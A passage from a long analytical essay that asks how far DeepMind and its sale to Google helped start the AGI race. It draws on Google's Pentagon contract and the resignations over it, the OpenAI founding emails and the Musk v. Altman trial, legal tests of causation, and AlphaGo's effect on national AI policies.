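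In May, DeepMind workers held a union vote as part of a campaign to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI (Fortune, 2026). Turner resigned in June. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts. She had told Bloomberg in April that the company responded to worried staff by telling them to trust its leaders. The Pentagon has not changed course, and it listed Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

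Google's Pentagon contract for Gemini is very hard to reconcile with the 2014 promise as Hassabis described it. Google DeepMind develops Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, so the contract puts DeepMind's technology to military use. Google may still not be in breach of the sale agreement, because the two sides may have changed the term, or it may have lapsed when Google merged its laboratories in 2023. Turner considers the founding promise broken, and he is right on the plain meaning of the words.

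### How the founders lost their leverage

Until the sale closed, the founders could refuse to sell. This was a strong threat because Google wanted the company and Facebook was also bidding for it. Once Google owned the shares, the founders had to rely on its goodwill or threaten to resign. Resigning would have been expensive because they were still waiting for part of their payment.

Their staff gave them some bargaining power for longer. Many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Hodson noted that Google would rather have them working for DeepMind than for Facebook or Apple. But a threat of mass resignation works only if people are willing to carry it out. Turner saw the same problem in 2026, when he wanted Dean, one of the most admired engineers at Google, to threaten to leave over the Pentagon contract. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat. Dean did leave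 in August, but Nolan reported that he left to start a company with Alphabet as a founding investor.

The choice of overseers caused a different problem. The founders wanted board members who understood AI and had enough standing to challenge Google, but in 2015 most people who fitted that description had conflicts of interest. Page, Brin and Schmidt had a large financial interest in Google's success, while Musk and Hoffman would soon support its new competitor, OpenAI. Of those known to have attended, Ord, a philosopher, was the closest to neutral, but he had no power to compel Google to do anything. A rule against investing in competitors would have helped, though it might also have kept Musk off the board.

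### Whether the conditions were worth asking for

According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Suleyman later concluded that the governance talks had been futile. Hassabis told Mallaby that he had first wanted to make AI safe in a "trustless" way, through rules that would work even if nobody trusted the people in charge. He then decided to focus on building trust with Google's leaders, so that he would be included in the discussion when a safety question came up.

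Hassabis had some reason to change his approach. The talks had taken up years of the founders' time, and an executive whom colleagues trust can influence hundreds of small decisions that no contract would cover. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented a worse deal with the Pentagon, but asks what else his position at Google has achieved, since Google's contract contains no binding safeguards and gives the military more freedom than OpenAI's does. OpenAI's leaders got better terms though they had not made a military ban a condition of selling their company.

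Unlike a well-written contract, influence of this kind also depends on one person's job and opinions. Hassabis said he was comfortable with more national security work, so he may not have tried very hard to stop it. In August 2026 he gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory, and employees saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, according to *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026).

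Turner draws the opposite lesson from the one the founders drew. He thinks their promises failed because they were too weak, and he wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually laws. Even in their weak form, the conditions may have been worth asking for. Bostrom could not think of another small company that had persuaded a large buyer to accept a body to oversee the ethical use of its inventions. The conditions also gave employees a standard that they could hold Google to twelve years later.

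Stronger legal tools existed in 2014. When Thomson, a Canadian publisher, bought the news agency Reuters in 2008, it kept a special share held by a separate company whose directors have a duty to protect the agency's independence. That share carries enough votes to block a hostile owner. DeepMind's founders could have asked for something similar, with independent trustees who could outvote Google if it broke a published condition. They could also have put DeepMind's most important technology in a trust and licensed it to Google under terms that ended the licence if Google used the technology for military purposes.

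Google might have rejected the deal over such terms. The founders would then have had to choose between Facebook's money, Musk's uncertain offer and staying independent, so they may have accepted the strongest promises they thought they could get. But no public account shows that they asked for a special share or a trust before the sale and that Google refused.

A binding ban would also have been costly to keep. Anthropic lost government business for holding to its limits, and the Pentagon would probably have pressured Google too. But Google's executives could have replied that they had no legal power to agree, which is easier to defend than an objection of conscience. Trustees could also have enforced a complete ban more easily than a list of forbidden uses. The employees who wrote to Pichai argued that on a classified network even Google's own representatives cannot know what the military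 does with a model. To enforce a ban on all military use, the trustees would only have needed to know that Google had signed the contract.

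## Whether DeepMind brought OpenAI into existence

OpenAI's founders left a fuller public record of their reasons than DeepMind's founders did, because Musk sued his co-founder Altman and OpenAI in 2024. The case made years of private emails public, and OpenAI published more of them to defend itself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* lists the messages in date order and marks those that OpenAI released.

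The emails are better evidence of why OpenAI began than what its founders have said since they fell out, because the emails are dated and the people who wrote them in 2015 had no lawsuit to prepare for. But each side had reason to release the emails that helped it, and the founders discussed some sensitive matters by phone, so a gap in the emails doesn't mean that nothing happened.

### From Altman's first email to the launch

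In May 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that trains start-up founders and invests in their companies. He emailed Musk at 9:10 pm on the 25th to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has a second copy of the email with the same wording, date and time.

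Altman expected to attract many of the top fifty or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would receive pay similar to a start-up's if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation".

In most of this email, Altman was repeating the DeepMind founders' own argument for going first, including Hassabis's wartime comparison. He added only that there was reason to distrust the leader because it was Google.

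On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan. The laboratory would "create the first general AI" and use it to give power to individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building. Altman proposed five overseers: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

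By midsummer, the two men had agreed to build AGI before anyone else did, and Altman had said which company he wanted to beat. That is enough to count as entering a race, because they were starting partly out of fear that another developer would get there first.

The next released email between them dates from 20 November, almost five months later. During that gap, in the summer, Altman and Musk met a group of possible recruits for OpenAI at a dinner near Menlo Park to talk about starting a laboratory. The group included Greg Brockman, who had run engineering at the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students Google had hired along with Hinton. None of the released emails mentions the dinner, so they don't establish its exact date or what anyone said there.

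In later emails, the founders argued about structure and money. Altman wanted a board made up of himself, Musk and Sutskever, which would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC. Two days later Brockman wrote that he hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group". Musk thought the planned announcement of $100 million was too small and would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he gave about $38 million, less than 4 per cent of the announced $1 billion.

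DeepMind first appears in the released emails on 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched. That morning, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's whole staff. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Altman asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Sutskever promised to join, and the founders announced OpenAI that afternoon. Musk then wrote to the new team that their competitors had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

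Altman's news was second-hand, and he may have exaggerated it. Brockman later listed the salaries that other laboratories had offered OpenAI's recruits. The only DeepMind offer on his list was $250,000 a year, to John Schulman, who thought he could negotiate it up to $300,000. But the rumour led OpenAI to raise the founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and to ask each person to promise to ignore counteroffers.

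### What Musk and his colleagues wrote about DeepMind afterwards

After OpenAI was founded, Musk often wrote about DeepMind. On 19 February 2016 he told his colleagues that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" was growing every year. He doubted it would pass 50 per cent within two or three years, but thought it would probably pass 10 per cent. He wanted OpenAI to find the best people in the world and work with "a high sense of urgency".

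Three days later, in a discussion about salaries, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told Brockman he could pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers, since otherwise OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

DeepMind had just given Musk a reason to worry. In January it had announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, years earlier than most experts expected. Musk's phrase about one mind also sounds like a hostile description of the one-laboratory plan. If so, a plan meant to prevent a race had given him a reason to join one, because he did not trust the people who would be in charge.

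Google's resources made DeepMind more frightening. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train neural networks, while OpenAI had 600. He wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of Brain's for AlphaGo, and he wanted OpenAI to have that many as soon as possible.

The founders were already discussing whether a non-profit could pay for this. OpenAI later wrote that they realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. It published this account to answer Musk's lawsuit, but Sutskever's emails from the time support it. Musk took part in the planning too, and according to OpenAI, he set up a new company on 15 September 2017 as a possible home for the laboratory. The non-profit structure was one of OpenAI's safeguards, so these plans are some evidence that the laboratory was ready to weaken its precautions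 to keep up.

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a major AI conference. Google had 83, while the leading universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the chart and warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he endorsed Karpathy's suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, which could supply the money. Musk was recommending his own company, so his pessimism about OpenAI's other options served his interests.

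Brockman disagreed about Tesla but shared some of the suspicion. In his reply he claimed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry group, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He also wrote that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". In April 2018 OpenAI put a version of this promise into its charter, committing to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. The charter did not specify who would qualify, and people who thought Hassabis might become a dictator were unlikely to have chosen DeepMind.

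Four days before Musk left the board that February, Shivon Zilis, his main link with OpenAI, urged him to do something about Hassabis. There was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down", she wrote, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk suggested a phone call but doubted he could do much. In December he told OpenAI's leaders that without dramatic changes they had no chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google, and that humanity's future was in the hands of "Demis". OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email, but PC Gamer found it in the trial exhibits.

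### The trial and what it left undecided

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business, and sought more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. He lost on 18 May, when the jury found that he had sued too late. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the nine jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

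The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its unanimous finding and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because there was "a substantial amount of evidence" that Musk had missed the deadline, according to Fortune (2026).

The verdict therefore doesn't settle DeepMind's role in OpenAI's founding, and a successful appeal wouldn't either, because a court could decide that OpenAI broke its promises without deciding why it was founded. The trial is useful for its exhibits and for the sworn testimony of the people involved, though they all had a great deal to gain or lose.

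*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk said on his first day as a witness, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." The word here means someone who unfairly favours humans over future digital beings. Musk testified that Page had predicted an AI utopia at a meeting in 2015 and had used the word when Musk raised the risks.

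Musk and Page probably had this quarrel, since other people have described it, but its date is uncertain. Isaacson puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues put it at his birthday party in July 2015. If the earlier date is right, the quarrel came before Google bought DeepMind and helps explain why Musk tried to stop the sale. If the later date is right, the insult came after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan. The two men may also have argued about the subject more than once.

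Whatever the date of the quarrel, the story helped Musk in court. His lawyers needed the jury to believe that he had founded a charity to protect humanity, and a quarrel in which he defended the human race suited that account well. The story also leaves out Altman, whose email shows that he proposed the laboratory to Musk. The testimony is good evidence that Musk distrusted Page, which his attempt to buy DeepMind had already shown, but poor evidence that the insult led to OpenAI's founding.

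According to AI Directory, Brockman testified that Musk had brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "fixated" on him. Brockman recalled that Musk asked at one dinner, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

Brockman had a strong interest in the outcome. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported his testimony that his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. It also helped his side to portray Musk as obsessed with a rival. But Musk's own emails from 2016 and 2018 support Brockman's account. The exact words at the dinner are less certain, because Brockman was recalling a private conversation from years before.

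Altman testified on 12 May to defend himself against the accusation that he "stole a charity", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). His email of May 2015 is better evidence of what he wanted at the start than any testimony eleven years later, with control of the company at stake.

PC Gamer reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed under questioning in September 2025, before the trial, that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015. He also said that Microsoft had followed DeepMind's work because of its breakthroughs. Microsoft was also a defendant, but Nadella had little to gain by exaggerating Google's lead. His evidence suggests that OpenAI's founders were right that Google was ahead.

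### What Musk wanted

Musk had at least three possible motives for backing OpenAI: fear that Google would control AI, distrust of Hassabis and resentment at losing DeepMind. The evidence is strongest for the first. He had told Hassabis before the sale that Page should not control the future of AI. In April 2016 he wrote to an aide that AI's power should not be "controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI". He was drafting a reply to a *New York Times* reporter, so he was writing for the public, but his words match what he had said in private.

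Musk was less worried about control when he would have it. During the 2017 talks about a new company, he insisted on owning 50 to 60 per cent of it, according to a message from Brockman. Musk testified that other investors would later have reduced his share. His emails from September 2017 partly support him, since he described a board of up to sixteen people on which he would have a quarter of the influence. But he also wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company".

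Sutskever and Brockman objected a week later in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's plan would let him become a dictator if he chose. They added, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." This is the best evidence that distrust of Hassabis went beyond Musk, because they were criticising Musk in the same email and had no need to agree with him about Hassabis to please him.

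However, all the written evidence of that distrust comes from after the launch. Musk had invested in Hassabis's company and then tried to buy it, which he was unlikely to do if he already thought its leader was evil. According to *Book Review*, Musk turned against Hassabis in 2014, after Hassabis rejected his bid, and later called him an evil genius, citing Hassabis's past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. So the distrust probably followed the sale.

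That order of events also suggests wounded pride. Mallaby writes that a year after the failed bid Musk was still bitter and wanted nobody to build AI if he could not. None of Musk's released emails mentions the bid, so this claim depends on Mallaby's sources, chiefly Hassabis. It fits Musk's wish in 2018 to attach OpenAI to Tesla, one of the two companies that Mallaby says Musk had hoped would take over DeepMind. But Musk also had a legitimate reason to suggest Tesla, because OpenAI needed far more money than it had, and Karpathy had made a serious case for it.

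Musk's resentment and fear are hard to tell apart because the sale caused both. If he believed that only he could be trusted with AGI, he would have seen losing it to Google as both an insult and a danger.

### What Altman and the researchers wanted

Altman had no failed bid to resent, and none of his released emails from before the launch mentions Hassabis. In his first email he gave fear of Google as the motive, but ambition probably played a part too. He named himself as one of the five people who would decide how to use AGI for the good of the world. In 2017 he wanted to be chief executive of the planned company, and in "Honest Thoughts" Sutskever and Brockman told him that his stated reasons kept changing and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* highlighted their doubts about his "political goals".

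Ambition explains why Altman wanted to run an important laboratory, but not why he chose AI in 2015, when as president of Y Combinator he could have started almost any kind of company. Google's lead made the project urgent and gave him a good way to win over Musk, who was known to be worried about Google. Altman may have believed what he wrote to Musk and also known that it would appeal to him.

Money mattered to some of the founders by 2017. Brockman wrote in his private journal that year, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI has complained that Musk's lawyers took extracts from the journal out of context. In any case, a note from 2017 is weak evidence of what motivated Brockman in 2015, when OpenAI was a non-profit offering him a salary.

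One undated note among the exhibits describes the project as "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever, gotta get there first". PC Gamer attributed it to Altman and guessed that "brain" meant neural chips. "Brain" almost certainly refers to Google Brain, and the diary-like style suggests that Brockman may have written the note. It is the most direct admission in these documents that someone inside OpenAI saw the work as a race.

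Belief in open research was a weaker motive than OpenAI's name suggests. Altman's June 2015 plan did not specify which work to share. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded a warning that publishing everything could help someone reckless build an unsafe AI. In an email that Musk answered with "Yup", Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was the right policy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

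The researchers' wish for an alternative to the big companies looks more sincere, because some of them gave up higher pay for it. Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000, plus a small, potentially valuable share in YC's start-ups. According to Altman, the team laughed off the expected counteroffers because DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing'" on its side. Altman was reassuring his main donor when he said this, so the salaries are better evidence than his account.

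Some of what the researchers disliked had nothing to do with safety. *Book Review* relates Mallaby's account that Sutskever loved OpenAI's respect for engineers, and that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as all brute force. But Sutskever left Google Brain to join OpenAI, and Zaremba turned down Facebook. Their choices show that they wanted to work outside large companies in general, not just outside Google, DeepMind's owner.

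### The safety meeting of August 2015

In Mallaby's more dramatic account, Hassabis invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith to the safety board's meeting at SpaceX. According to the passage that *Book Review* quotes, both guests went on to "double-cross" him by exploiting what they had learned about DeepMind's plans. If this is right, DeepMind's safety condition helped create its chief rival.

The dates rule out the strongest version of this story, that the August meeting gave Musk the idea for OpenAI. Altman proposed the laboratory on 25 May, and Musk agreed to the detailed plan on 24 June, at least five weeks before the meeting. Altman isn't among the people reported to have attended, and his emails already contained the purpose, the non-profit structure and the plan to recruit the best researchers.

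The meeting may still have hastened the work. In June the founders had a plan for a handful of people in a borrowed building, and by late November they had a draft announcement, a standard job offer and lawyers working on the rules. An afternoon spent hearing about DeepMind's progress could have helped move them along, as could the recruiting dinner or simply the passing of five months. In the November emails, Musk justified the $1 billion announcement by what Google and Facebook were spending, which he could have learned from a newspaper rather than from the meeting.

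To show that Musk used confidential information, Mallaby would need something like an email in which Musk passed on DeepMind's research plans, or a recruit who remembered hearing about them from him. No released email contains such evidence. When Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress", AlphaGo's first victory was already public.

Hoffman's case is less clear. He was not among the five overseers in Altman's June plan, and he does not appear in the released emails from 2015. By 14 December, Fortune (2015) had named him among the people who started OpenAI. He could have joined before or after the SpaceX meeting, so what he heard there may have persuaded him. But he was one backer among several, and Musk and Altman had agreed to go ahead without him.

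The emails also make Musk look worse because they show that when he hosted DeepMind's safety board in August, he had already agreed to help build "the first general AI" elsewhere. He should have told Hassabis or stayed away, and Mallaby's account implies he did neither. Hassabis had good reason to feel betrayed, but he seems to have been wrong about when the betrayal began.

### A response to DeepMind, to its owner or to Google

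OpenAI could have been a reaction to DeepMind itself, to Google's ownership of DeepMind, or to Google's power in AI generally. The table lists the rival that OpenAI's founders and their associates named in each of the most relevant messages.

| Date | Writer | Rival named | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman | Google | Who should build AI first |
| 22 November 2015 | Musk | Google and Facebook | How much money to announce |
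| 11 December 2015 | Altman | DeepMind | Counteroffers to staff |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | Pay, and what would happen if DeepMind won |
| 20 September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Hassabis | Who might become an AGI dictator |
| 31 January 2018 | Musk | Google | OpenAI's chances of keeping up |
| 16 February 2018 | Zilis | Hassabis | How to slow him down |
| 26 December 2018 | Musk | DeepMind, Google and Hassabis | OpenAI's chances of keeping up |

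OpenAI's founders wrote about Google when they were deciding to start OpenAI, and about DeepMind or Hassabis mostly after they had started it. That counts against the view that DeepMind by itself brought OpenAI into existence. In the released emails, nobody cites DeepMind's funding as a precedent, and nobody in 2015 complains that its work was careless.

But by May 2015 Google had owned DeepMind for sixteen months, and DeepMind had said from its founding that it wanted to build AGI. When Altman worried about Google building it first, he must have been thinking at least partly of DeepMind. He might have worried about Google anyway because of Google Brain, but Brain had not declared that aim.

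Musk objected mainly to Google's ownership of DeepMind. He had been content to hold shares in the company while it was independent and became hostile once it belonged to Page. His change in attitude is the strongest support for the claim that the sale, more than the founding, helped to start the race. The Brain chips that DeepMind rented for AlphaGo also support this claim, because they show how Google's resources turned a company Musk could have bought into one he thought nobody could match.

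DeepMind's success mattered most after OpenAI's launch, when it made Musk and his colleagues hurry, pay more and seek much more money. Karpathy cited DeepMind's operating expenses, which he put at about $250 million for 2016, to show how expensive serious AI research had become.

The documents therefore support a limited version of the charge. Altman gave Google's lead in AI, which the purchase of DeepMind had increased, as his reason for proposing OpenAI. The sale also gave Musk a personal reason to fund OpenAI, and DeepMind's later results led OpenAI to work faster. But OpenAI might still have been founded without the sale, because Altman had other ambitions and the researchers wanted an alternative to Facebook as well as to Google.

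### Anthropic and xAI

Mallaby sees the same pattern in later laboratories. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he said that OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. He called this "a competitive safety thing". He is probably too generous about OpenAI, since Altman wrote more in his emails about who should control AGI than about how to make it safe. Mallaby's account is weaker evidence of the Anthropic founders' motives than Altman's email is for OpenAI, because it does not come from the founders themselves.

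Musk's own statements provide more evidence about xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023. In October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he complained to Altman that it was "a bait and switch". He told the jury that by late 2022 he thought Altman was trying to "steal the charity", which he needed the jury to believe. By then he distrusted OpenAI much as he had distrusted Google in 2015, and he again responded by starting a competitor. If DeepMind's sale contributed to xAI, it did so mostly through OpenAI, after a long series of free decisions by Musk, Altman and their colleagues.

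## What would have happened without DeepMind

Altman proposed OpenAI because he did not want Google to build AGI first, but Google's strength in AI came only partly from DeepMind. Google already had a neural-network group and had bought Hinton's group. How far DeepMind caused the race therefore depends on what everyone else would have done without it. Any answer is a counterfactual, and nobody can rerun 2010 to check it. Lawyers face the same difficulty when an injury has more than one possible cause, and they have developed tests for it.

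### Three tests of causation

Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. *The Structure Model Interpretation of Wright's NESS Test* (2003) explains that this fits ordinary ideas about causation but gives strange results in cases of overdetermination, where an outcome had several causes and each was enough to produce it alone. Suppose two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough. The house would have burned down even if only one of them had started a fire, so under the but-for test neither person caused the loss.

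The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. An act passes the test if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to bring about the outcome, and the rest of that set would not have been enough without it. In an example from the article, summarised in Wikisum's *Wright*, seven defendants each release one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to do the harm. Under the but-for test, none of them caused the harm, because removing any one defendant would still leave six units. Under Wright's test, all seven did, because each is a necessary part of some group of five.

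Wright's NESS test built on the work of H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. Fumerton and Kress (2001) reported in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider his version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021), Wright separates what caused an injury from who is legally responsible for it. Finding that DeepMind helped cause the race would not show that its founders did anything wrong.

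DeepMind passes Wright's test fairly easily. OpenAI needed an organiser, a rich backer, researchers willing to leave their jobs, and a leader in AI that all of them distrusted. DeepMind helped to make Google that leader. Google Brain did too, but a second contributor does not stop the first from being a cause. But Nvidia, which made the chips, and Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel, would also pass, so the test can show that DeepMind was one of the causes but not whether it was a large one.

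Wright also distinguished two kinds of overdetermination, and both may apply here. In duplicative causation, several causes work together although fewer would have been enough, as with the pollution. DeepMind and Google Brain may both have frightened Altman in this way. In preemptive causation, one cause produces the effect before another can, as when a gunman kills a man who has already drunk a slow poison. If some other entrepreneur would have started an AGI laboratory in 2018, OpenAI preempted it. DeepMind could then still have helped cause the actual race, even though a race would have started without it.

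The most useful test for DeepMind is whether its actions made a race more likely or earlier. Smoking causes lung cancer in this sense because it raises the risk, although many smokers never get the disease and some non-smokers do. The test suits the charge against DeepMind, which includes speeding up a race as well as starting one, and it allows for large and small effects. Its weakness is that it requires probabilities, and nobody can measure the chance that OpenAI would have existed without DeepMind.

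### Who was already competing

Google Brain began in 2011 as a part-time project run by Jeff Dean, his colleague Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor. In 2012 the group used 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network on 10 million still images from YouTube. The images were not labeled, but part of the network came to respond strongly to cats. DeepMind was not involved in this project, and Google's interest in large neural networks did not depend on DeepMind.

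A much smaller system had a bigger effect that autumn. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses per photograph. Their program, now known as AlexNet, missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. They trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so other laboratories could easily try the same method. AlexNet set off a race to hire AI researchers, according to a second blogger's *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography.

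In December 2012, Hinton auctioned the company he had formed with the two students. He ran the auction from a hotel at Lake Tahoe, where the field was holding its main conference. After each new bid, the other bidders had an hour to beat it. DeepMind had little cash, so it offered shares and was soon out of the bidding. The but-for test has a clear answer here, because Google, Microsoft and Baidu would almost certainly have bid the price up to $44 million without DeepMind. Large companies were already competing for the best neural network researchers.

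Baidu lost the auction and opened its own deep-learning institute the following month. In 2014 it hired Ng to lead its AI research, including a new laboratory in Silicon Valley, and planned to spend $300 million there over five years. Dario Amodei worked at that laboratory, then at Google Brain and OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic. He is now chief executive of Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors, and he trained at two laboratories, Baidu's and Google Brain, that would have existed without DeepMind.

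This is good evidence that a contest over neural networks was coming anyway, but weaker evidence that a race to AGI was coming. Google, Baidu and Facebook (which opened its laboratory after failing to buy DeepMind) mainly wanted better search, speech recognition and image recognition, and none had declared it was trying to build AGI.

A few smaller companies had set out to build AGI. Vicarious, which Dileep George and Scott Phoenix founded in California in 2010, wanted to build AI that could think like a human. In March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind, Vicarious announced another $40 million in funding from investors including Musk and Zuckerberg, who had both just failed to buy DeepMind. They may have been interested in Vicarious anyway, or they may have wanted a replacement for DeepMind, in which case the sale to Google helped another AGI company raise money.

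Vicarious never became a serious threat to Google, though, and Alphabet bought it in 2022. Earlier companies with similar aims had even less effect. Around 2000, Legg worked at Webmind, a New York start-up that wanted to build a thinking machine and ran out of money in 2001. George had co-founded Numenta in 2005, which studied the brain for ways to build intelligent machines. None of these companies frightened a billionaire into starting a rival, which suggests that an AGI company starts a race only if it looks likely to succeed.

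### What DeepMind added

Other companies had made AGI their goal before DeepMind, but DeepMind was the first of them to produce results that the whole field admired. It published in leading scientific journals and hired respected academics, which made AGI less embarrassing for researchers to discuss. Its sale to Google also showed what a buyer would pay for a company pursuing AGI. Google Brain probably could not have had the same effect at that time, because it did not present its work as a step towards AGI.

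DeepMind's main technical contribution was deep reinforcement learning, the method behind its Atari program. Training neural networks with rewards was an old idea. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a small neural network to play backgammon very well by having it play against itself, but other researchers had trouble making the method work reliably on other problems. DeepMind's improved Atari program, described in *Nature* in February 2015, used the same method for 49 games and scored at least three-quarters as well as a professional games tester on 29 of them. Someone else would probably have managed this eventually, but few groups in 2012 had all the necessary skills.

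DeepMind's rivals then used the method. OpenAI spent much of its first few years on reinforcement learning and released a set of practice problems that included Atari games. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a way to train reinforcement learning systems using people's judgements of which of two results was better. OpenAI later used this approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, so DeepMind contributed to the product that embarrassed Google.

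The most important part of ChatGPT, the transformer, came from elsewhere in Google. Eight researchers, most of them at Google Brain and Google Research and none at DeepMind, introduced it in 2017. A transformer is a kind of neural network that can relate every word in a passage to every other word. Older language networks read one word at a time, but a transformer could process the whole passage at once during training, which made it practical to train very large networks on large amounts of text. OpenAI began building its GPT models on this design in 2018.

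The blogger Peter McCluskey says in his *Book Review* that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve just from more computing power and data, and fell behind for a while. It later used transformers for AlphaFold, and showed with a family of language models called Chinchilla that developers had been training models on too little data for their size. By then OpenAI was already well ahead in language models.

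The transformer, which Google invented, is the best evidence that powerful chatbots were possible without DeepMind. But Google did not rush to sell a chatbot. OpenAI trained larger and larger models and then released one to the public. If DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI, it also affected how soon someone used the transformer in this way.

### How AlphaGo changed the competition

AlphaGo made DeepMind famous outside AI. A Go board has 361 points, which allows too many possible games for any computer to check. AlphaGo used one neural network, trained at first on games between people, to suggest moves, and another to estimate who was winning. It then searched ahead through only the most promising moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in Seoul. Hassabis now calls it "maybe the start of the modern AI era", according to a transcript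 from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

The AlphaGo match cannot have caused OpenAI's founding, which came three months earlier. Its clearest effect on a government was in South Korea. Two days after the match ended, the South Korean government announced about a trillion won ($860 million) of AI funding over five years. Officials may already have been preparing some of this, but the timing leaves little doubt that AlphaGo made them hurry.

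If the common account is right, AlphaGo had a larger effect on China. In May 2017, an improved version beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", comparing them to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

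China was already pursuing AI before AlphaGo, though the order of events gives some support to the story that AlphaGo prompted China's 2017 AI plan. Baidu tried to buy Hinton's company in 2012, and Baidu's founder, Robin Li, proposed a national AI project called China Brain in March 2015. A government plan for the internet economy included AI that July. In October 2016 the White House published reports on AI, which gave Chinese officials another reason to act. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority in Beijing and brought the 2017 plan forward, but it did not give the Chinese government the idea of competing in AI.

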